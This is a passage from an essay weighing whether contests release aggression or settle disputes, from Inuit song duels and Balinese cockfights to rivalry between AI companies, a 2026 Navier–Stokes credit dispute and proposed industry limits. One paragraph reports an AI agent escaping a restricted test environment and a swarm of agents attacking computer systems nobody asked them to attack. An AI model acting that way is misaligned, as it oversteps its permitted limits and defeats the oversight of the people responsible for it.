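None of the three cases counts how much harm participants did after a display compared with people who had not taken part. Briggs saw delight on the faces of people beating dogs, and general calm at other times. Geertz attended dozens of cockfights without seeing an open quarrel between men, but he did not observe them at home afterward. His only figures on violence between people concern December 1965, when Balinese killed 40,000 to 80,000 people, mostly other Balinese, after a failed coup in the Indonesian capital. That was 2 to 4 percent of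 the island's population. Geertz calls it nonsense to say that cockfighting caused the massacre. Cockfighting evidently did not prevent the massacre either, though political killings depend on much more than individual anger.

Historians might be able to test whether beating dogs kept the Utku peaceful. If it did, violence should have risen first in the families that gave up their dogs first, as snowmobiles replaced most dog teams in the Canadian Arctic in the 1960s and 1970s. Comparing the years before and after snowmobiles would not be enough, because families were also moving into larger settlements where alcohol was easier to get.

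### Fighting to end a quarrel

In many societies people fight to end a dispute, whereas cockfights rarely settle anything between the birds' owners. In *The Invention of Fistfighting*, Buckner searched ethnographers' reports on the 40 hunter-gatherer societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample to test a theory that men's hands and faces evolved for punching. He found wrestling, fistfights or duels with weapons in 32 of the societies.

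| Kind of fight | Societies | Share of the 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrestling | 28 | 88% |
| Duels with weapons | 17 | 53% |
| Fistfighting | 10 | 31% |

Many of these fights had limits. Among the Botocudo of Brazil, opponents took turns hitting each other with long sticks. When two armed groups from the same Manus village in Melanesia confronted each other, people took away their spears before they fought by hand. Near Monterey, California, an eighteenth-century Spanish explorer saw men fight with bone scrapers until one bled, and then make up. When a drunk Sirionó man in Bolivia punched his opponent instead of wrestling him, onlookers shouted that he was fighting unfairly, "like a white man".

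Buckner did not record how often these fights ended a quarrel, and some may not have involved one. His example of wrestling among the Pomo of California describes how a man wins a match but does not mention a dispute.

Buckner's list also can't show whether wrestling replaces more dangerous fighting, because he left out eight societies for which he found none of the three kinds of fight. Among the societies he listed, wrestling was less common in those with weapon duels (14 of 17, or 82 percent) than in those without (14 of 15, or 93 percent), which slightly suggests substitution. If the eight omitted societies really had none of these fights, only 14 of the 23 societies without weapon duels had wrestling (61 percent), and the pattern reverses.

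The Tiwi of northern Australia used to settle disputes with clubs and spears. In the 1930s a Catholic missionary taught them to use their fists instead, and by 1954 spear fights had disappeared. Buckner reports that Tiwi men had realized that white settlers and their courts objected less to fistfights. A supporter of the drive-discharge model might say that fistfights released the same aggression less dangerously, but the threat of punishment could explain the change even if men were as willing to hurt each other as before.

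### Inuit song duels

In a song duel, two Inuit with a grievance mocked each other in song before their community, often while drumming. Qitsualik explains in the newspaper column *Nunani* that listeners laughed if they approved of the lyrics and stayed silent if they did not. Nunatsiaq News describes two famous rivals who lived west of Hudson Bay about a century ago. Kanaihuaq sang about Utahaania's sexual misconduct with close relatives, and Utahaania replied with a song about Kanaihuaq being thrashed by his wife in a fight.

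In a 1980 article quoted in the Via Negativa blog post *Arms and the poet (cont'd)*, Penelope Eckert and Russell Newmark explain how two men could go on living in the same camp after a song duel. They write that the duel was both a festive performance and a way to air grievances. The singers had to behave as if everything they sang was ironic, so the audience judged that the loser had sung less well than his opponent, not that he was guilty of anything serious.

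Briggs (2000), in *Conflict Management in a Modern Inuit Community*, also found that singers won by performing well. The duel did not allow arguments or rebuttals, and it concealed the real reasons for the quarrel. This concealment is hard to reconcile with Kanaihuaq's accusation. But according to Nunatsiaq News, the audience already knew about the events, while an outsider would often have needed the songs explained. Perhaps the ambiguity was in how seriously the singer meant the accusation.

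Song duels did not end violence among the Inuit. Briggs (1994) writes in *Why Don’t You Kill Your Baby Brother?* that murder occurred in many, perhaps all, Inuit societies and seems to have been very frequent in some. Qitsualik describes families who took turns avenging killings, each time more savagely, whether or not other people approved. There might have been more killing without song duels, but nobody has the figures to compare.

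Surviving accounts probably make the duels look more successful than they were. People remembered good duelling songs and performed them again for entertainment, but had less reason to repeat songs from a duel that ended in a stabbing. Qitsualik never saw a song duel, even in the 1950s among the Netsilik Inuit, who were known for them.

Violence rose in some places after the duels declined. In East Greenland, where communities had used duels to arbitrate serious conflicts, *L'expression de la violence dans la société ammassalimiut (Côte orientale du Groenland)* reports an alarming increase in violence over two decades. People may have lost an outlet for anger or a way of settling disputes, but much else changed too. *Changing Patterns of Conflict Management and Aggression among Inuit Youth* lists larger communities, more drinking and the influence of southern mass media as changes in the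 Canadian Arctic. Briggs argues that methods that kept the peace in hunting camps could not work in a modern settlement.

### How a contest can limit harm without releasing anger

A contest may prevent a worse fight by showing who would win it. Suppose two men claim the same fishing spot, which is worth 10 to each of them. A knife fight would cost each man 2 in injuries on average, and each thinks he has an 80 percent chance of winning. Each man therefore expects a fight to be worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 to him. Neither will accept a share worth less than 6, and the whole spot is worth only 10, so they can't agree on how to share it.

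Now suppose they wrestle first, and both conclude that the winner would also have an 80 percent chance in a knife fight. The winner still wants at least 6. The loser now expects 0.2 × 10 − 2 = 0 from a knife fight, so he should prefer any share to fighting. The men can agree that the winner will fish there three days out of four, even if both are as angry as before.

In general, two people can't find a division that both prefer to fighting when

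(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) × *V* > *c*₁ + *c*₂

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are each man's estimate of his own chance of winning, *V* is the value of what they are fighting over, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs each expects from a fight. Before the wrestling match, the left side is 6 and the right side is 4. After it, the left side is 0. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used similar reasoning to explain why states go to war when both would be better off with a deal.

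This works only if the contest is a good guide to who would win the fight it replaces. If the loser thinks he could ambush the winner at night with a 70 percent chance of success, fighting seems worth 5 to him. The two men's demands then add up to 11, so the wrestling match has not settled their dispute.

A trial of strength can also shift the harm to someone else, even if it spares the contestants a worse fight. The explorer Samuel Hearne, who travelled with the Chipewyan of northern Canada in the 1770s, reported that men wrestled for wives and the stronger man took the woman.

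Contests can also end disputes by producing a verdict that both sides accept, even if it doesn't show who is stronger or who is right. A song duel can do this, as could a coin toss. Both sides must trust the judge. Geertz never saw anyone question a Balinese umpire's decision, and men brought their cocks only to fights with umpires they respected. The umpire also collected the main bet in cash before the fight, so the loser did not have to hand money to a rival in front of everyone. If people suspect cheating, the contest can become a reason to fight. Geertz had heard that crowds sometimes punished cheats immediately and severely.

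Many people keep fighting because they don't want to look weak. A rule that ends a fight at first blood lets both men stop after showing courage, and a man who loses a song duel can say that he is only a bad singer. But a public defeat can humiliate people. Geertz reports that a man who loses an important cockfight sometimes wrecks his family's shrines and curses the gods. Enemies may also use the contest to announce a feud. A formal break between two people often begins when one of them bets against his own group in an important match, and often ends when one backs the other's bird.

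Onlookers can keep fighters within the rules if they care more about peace than about who wins, but the fighters' relatives may not. In 1971 the filmmaker Timothy Asch and the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded a fight in a Yanomami village in Venezuela, which they released as *The Ax Fight*. A visitor had beaten a woman who refused to give him plantains, and one of her relatives attacked him with a club. Within minutes relatives had joined in on both sides, some with machetes and axes, turning a fight between two men into one between two families. A young man collapsed after someone hit him with the blunt side of an axe. Nobody died, and the men still held back to some extent, since a blow with the sharp edge would probably have killed him.

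Geertz observed that cockfights within a village worsened quarrels between its factions, while matches against other villages helped repair them. A contest may therefore unite people at home by giving them a common opponent.

Researchers could test whether a contest releases anger or settles a dispute by watching how the contestants later treat other people. If a song duel releases anger, both singers should be slower to quarrel with anyone for a while, even if the audience never chose a winner. If it only settles their dispute, they should leave each other alone but quarrel with other people as readily as before.

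### Elias and Dunning on sport and self-control

In a village, neighbours have to enforce the limits on a fight, but in a modern country police and courts do much of this work. The German-born sociologist Norbert Elias thought that this change had altered people's feelings as well as their behaviour. He set out the theory in *The Civilizing Process* (1939), and he and his British colleague Eric Dunning applied it to sport in *Quest for Excitement* (1986).

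Elias begins with the state. As European kings disarmed their rivals, nobles could no longer take what they wanted by force and had to compete for favour at court, where an outburst of temper could ruin them. Trade and government also made people depend on more strangers, so being predictable became more important. Over generations, parents taught their children self-control, which became a habit. People also came to find violence disgusting.

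On this account, sport became less violent for the same reasons. In the ancient Greek pankration, a mixture of boxing and wrestling, fighters could strangle each other and break fingers. In 564 BC the judges at Olympia crowned a man named Arrhachion, who had died in a stranglehold just as his opponent gave up. Elias contrasted this with modern boxing and wrestling, whose rules forbid much of what the Greeks allowed. He also pointed to English fox-hunting, in which riders left the killing to the hounds and took their pleasure in the chase. Dunning traced a similar change in football, which had once been a brawl between villages. When English clubs founded the Football Association in 1863, they banned deliberately kicking an opponent's shins.

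Elias linked the English origin of many sports to politics. After the civil wars of the seventeenth century, landowners gradually learned to hand over power to their opponents after losing a vote. The same class then drew up rules for their pastimes. Both changes required them to trust that an opponent who won would not destroy them.

Elias and Dunning agree with the drive-discharge model that sport meets an emotional need, but they think the need is for excitement. Life in an orderly society is safe and often dull, and people can seldom shout, weep or panic in public. A close match lets them feel suspense, fear and triumph without much danger. They go to become tense as well as to release tension. Elias and Dunning compare this pleasure with Aristotle's catharsis, but in their account people don't need stored-up aggression to enjoy a match.

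Elias and Dunning's prediction about societies, however, is closer to the culture-pattern model. They expect games to become gentler as the rest of life becomes more restrained, because players and the public bring their self-control with them. Under the drive-discharge model, people should instead need rougher games. Elias and Dunning's prediction fits the cross-cultural finding that combative sport and war tend to occur together. Homicide rates are consistent with their broader theory. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that England had more than 20 killings a year per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages and about 1 in the twentieth century.

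Two long trends in the same direction are weak evidence that one process caused both. The Dutch sociologist Ruud Stokvis argued that Elias and Dunning paid too much attention to violence, which was never an issue in many sports. People also had practical reasons to write down rules. Gamblers needed to know what counted as a win, and schools that played by different rules could not easily play each other.

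Other critics dispute the idea that people control themselves better where states are stronger. The Semai and the Utku controlled their anger without a state of their own, while strong European states organized two world wars and the Holocaust. Elias replied that civilizing processes can reverse. That is reasonable as history, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless its defenders can predict when a reversal will happen.

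English football hooliganism raised the same difficulty, because it spread from the 1960s on in a country that should have been growing more restrained. Dunning and his colleagues at the University of Leicester attributed it mainly to the roughest parts of the working class, which they thought the civilizing process had affected least. The anthropologist Gary Armstrong, who spent years with hooligans in Sheffield, disputed this explanation.

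Mixed martial arts is another awkward case. The Ultimate Fighting Championship began in the United States in 1993 with few rules besides bans on biting and eye-gouging. It became popular while the American homicide rate was falling by about half. A supporter of the drive-discharge model might take this as evidence that the sport provides an outlet, though homicide had begun to fall before the sport existed. Defenders of Elias can point out that the sport soon adopted gloves, weight classes and a longer list of fouls. They can also argue that only people with great self-control can enjoy such a spectacle safely. But if both rougher and gentler sports count as signs of self-control, Elias's theory no longer predicts how sport will change.

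## What the models imply for redirecting rivalry over AI

Lorenz thought the space race might serve as an outlet for hostility between nations. Someone who agrees with him could propose that companies and governments compete for prestige in harmless contests, such as using AI to solve famous mathematical problems, so that they compete less over dangerous AI capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks.

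Applying either model to this proposal means extrapolating from individuals and mostly small societies to large organisations. Boxing might calm an AI engineer for an evening, but investors, boards and governments decide how fast the engineer's company works. However, a few executives run the leading AI companies, and their personal rivalries may affect the industry more than soldiers' moods affect a war.

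### What the rivals want

An AI company may race because it wants people to admire it as the best (status), because it wants a rival to fail (hostility), or because a more capable system would bring it money or power (advantage). Governments can have the same motives, though for them military security is a large part of the advantage. A trophy could satisfy a wish for status, and beating a rival in public could satisfy hostility. Neither outlet would remove the advantage of building the most capable system first, and neither model implies otherwise.

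People in the industry mostly explain the race in terms of advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) opposes a halt to AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of both companies, describes a race for market share and investors' money. He notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. Executives have good reason not to admit wanting to humiliate a competitor, so these explanations probably understate the other motives.

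A simple economic model shows why the mix of motives matters. Two equally able companies each choose how much effort to put into a race, and each company's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If winning is worth *V*, a company that puts in *x* against a rival's *y* can expect

*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *y*) − *x*

When each company chooses its best reply to the other, each puts in effort of *V* ÷ 4. If winning is worth 100, made up of 85 for advantage, 10 for status and 5 for hostility, each company puts in 25. A mathematics contest that fully satisfied the wish for status and the hostility would leave a prize of 85, and each company would still put in about 21. If status and hostility made up 80 of the 100 instead, the same contest would cut each company's effort from 25 to 5.

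Nobody knows the real proportions. The contest could also increase the advantage, for example if the winner attracts customers and investors who make the next stage of the race more valuable. If the advantage rose from 85 to 100, effort would return to its original level.

### What should happen after a public victory

Suppose one AI company beats another in a widely reported mathematics contest. On the drive-discharge model, both should put less effort into the dangerous race for a while, because in Lorenz's theory competing releases aggression whether or not the competitor wins. On the culture-pattern model, the contest should spread the habits of racing. Managers would pay bonuses for beating the other company, and recruiters would look for people who enjoy doing so.

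If contests instead contain conflict through rules and verdicts, the result depends on whether both companies trust the judge and whether the loser can tolerate losing. A good contest might end a quarrel over who has the better mathematicians without changing anything else the companies do.

| Account | Effort on dangerous capabilities | Racing language, rewards and recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Drive-discharge | Falls for a while | Fall for a while |
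| Culture-pattern | Rises | Spread |
| Containment | Falls only if the contest settles what the companies were racing over | Fall if the loser accepts the verdict, rise if not |
| Advantage alone | Changes only if the result changes what being first is worth | Change with whatever helps to raise money or win over politicians |

Researchers would need records from well before and well after the contest to tell these accounts apart. Useful records would include spending on training, the time each company spends testing a model before release, the wording of job advertisements and speeches, and what managers get bonuses for. A company can change its rhetoric quickly, but it buys chips and plans training months ahead, so unchanged spending a week after a contest would show very little.

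Release dates are also ambiguous. A company may release a model early because it wants to beat a rival or because the model passed its safety tests sooner than expected. To tell which, researchers would have to know how much testing the company had planned and whether it skipped any.

A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing if it also compared narrow winners with narrow losers, as the World Cup study did. But only a few companies build the most capable models, so this would take many contests. Researchers would also have to separate a company's effort on the contest from its effort on dangerous capabilities, which is difficult when one model serves both purposes.

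### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, a race to solve the famous Navier–Stokes problem showed how bitter competition for prestige can become, even in a field as peaceful as mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down.

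Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, in what Buckmaster describes as a personal collaboration. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he says that on 15 August they proved that a flow governed by the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down under a smooth outside force.

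OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, so they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. In about 50 hours, about 100 agents, or copies of the model working together, solved a version of the Euler problem in which no outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. 88 hours after the effort began, about 10,000 agents had proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

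OpenAI contacted the two mathematicians on 6 September, and both sides had published their results by 8 September. The mathematician Tao (2026) called the pair's work "a remarkable achievement" and wrote that outside events had made them release it far earlier than planned.

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives both accounts and says it has not independently verified either. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and that he threatened Buckmaster's career. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI's claim to have used very little human input proved untrue.

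Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof, which he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to co-author. He admits asking why anyone would risk their career over accusations he considered unfounded, and has apologized for the remark. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Bubeck and the rest of the team had acted with integrity, and that OpenAI had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize.

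There is also a dispute about data. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It says it cannot rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports a firmer denial, but only for Buckmaster's prompts from the last two months, which OpenAI says it was "impossible" for the system to have used. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI is less sure about earlier data.

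OpenAI was not after the prize money, since it spent more than the prize was worth and says it does not intend to claim it. Altman said the team was curious whether its model could do what Anthropic's was rumoured to have done. That sounds like a wish for status, but a spectacular proof also advertises a product. Bubeck said OpenAI wanted to test its new model, a third possible motive and an ordinary part of developing AI.

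The events that followed could be read as discharge, but OpenAI and Amodei gave other reasons for them. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that same month, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it paused because an AI agent had escaped from a restricted test environment. Amodei called for slower progress within a week of the proof's publication. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, neither about mathematics: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

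A supporter of the culture-pattern model could reply that one contest led to another. In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster had gone on to the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, again with extensive help from AI. But mathematicians often try to strengthen a result, and these two were working on such problems before OpenAI joined in.

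The containment account explains more of the quarrel. Both sides had their proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and they argued about credit rather than correctness. They had no judge who could settle credit in time. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) says the institute's rules cover credit as well as correctness, but it calls the process "deliberately unhurried", and the rivals were making decisions within hours. They also had no agreed rule about what a company should do when it hears that somebody else is close to a solution.

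Still, one case isn't enough to decide between the models. There was no similar pair of companies that stayed out of the contest, and too much else happened in September. Outsiders also can't see how much effort OpenAI and Anthropic put into dangerous capabilities before and after the contest.

The case does show that such contests give companies a reason to build more capable models, which they can then use for other purposes. OpenAI says the model that found the proof was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, another of its models. A chess tournament between the companies' staff would avoid this problem, but investors probably wouldn't care who won.

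### Describing AI as a race

If racing is partly a habit, the way people talk about AI may help spread it. An early paper on this concern, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), separates the risks of describing AI development as a race from the risks of an actual race, and warns that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. A company that believes its rival is skipping tests may skip its own, even if that belief is false.

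They also thought the language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. Changing the language would not produce more researchers, but it might help if some of the race exists only because each side believes the other is racing.

Companies may also promote the idea of a race because it is useful to them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making the case for a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese dominance. The article draws on research by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. It traces how the idea of a race spread but does not measure the idea's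 effect on behaviour.

This makes public rhetoric a poor test of the culture-pattern model. If companies talk about China to discourage regulation, they will do so more when politicians are considering a new law, regardless of who has just won a mathematics contest. Bonuses and hiring decisions would be better evidence of what a company values, because the company has less reason to use them to influence politicians.

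The race may be dangerous even if nobody exaggerates it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) collects papers by technology and security specialists on competition to build AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It considers whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone succeeds. It argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to the problem and proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. These proposals are meant to manage strategic advantage, which would still be at stake if the rivals were given a harmless contest.

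The public does not seem to want an AI race without rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that support for regulating AI was highest in the United Kingdom and in the two countries usually described as the main rivals, China and the United States. It was lowest in South Africa and India, though still substantial. In an experiment that varied the features of proposed rules, respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred giving authority to governments rather than companies.

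The survey did not test whether talk of a race weakens that support. Researchers could test this by giving all respondents the same facts about American and Chinese AI, presenting the situation as a race to a random half and as a shared safety problem to the rest, and then asking whether they support a particular safety rule. Ideally, the respondents would include officials and company managers, since they make the decisions. Even then, a difference between the two groups' answers would not show that anyone would skip a safety test.

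### Agreeing on limits

Developers have also proposed agreements that would change the incentives directly. Such an agreement could work even if both sides remained as hostile and eager for status as before.

In the earlier model, with a prize of 100, each company puts in 25 and wins half the time, so it can expect 50 − 25 = 25. If both agree to put in only 10, each still wins half the time and can expect 40. But a company that secretly raises its effort to about 22 while its rival keeps to 10 wins 68 percent of the time and can expect about 47. The honest company can then expect only about 22, less than the 25 it could expect without an agreement.

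An agreement therefore needs a way to catch cheats and a penalty large enough to deter them. In this example, the penalty must exceed about 7 if inspectors catch every cheat, or about 14 if they catch half.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. As Constantin points out, their post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

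They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, credits to Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next word as if choosing among four equally likely words, so a lower score is better. A shared measure would make it easier to agree on whether a company had passed a limit. But the companies would also have to test their models on the same text and let someone check the results. A company might also use later training to make its model better at hacking without much improving its score.

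Amodei's plans deal more directly with checking. In September he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI development, and their governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. In November he suggested putting five principles into law, including a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

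The United States government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord in late September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord can help companies that already want to be careful, but it does little to stop a company from cheating if it would benefit from cheating.

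Amodei hopes to redirect some of the rivalry through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This resembles the proposal for harmless contests, because companies would compete for a good reputation, but it doesn't rely on discharge. Companies would adopt safer practices because these bring rewards, as in the culture-pattern model, and a reputation for safety would become part of their commercial advantage.

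The evidence for this effect is Amodei's own recruiting experience, and he has an interest in believing that his strategy works. He also admits that it works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Karpf agrees with him that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Anthropic is winning the race.

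Anthropic has since given its rivals an opportunity to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably do what its developers intend). He calls this a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Other companies will probably start delaying their own training until they meet similar standards if the Race to the Top is strong enough, or use the six weeks to catch up if the advantage of being first is stronger.
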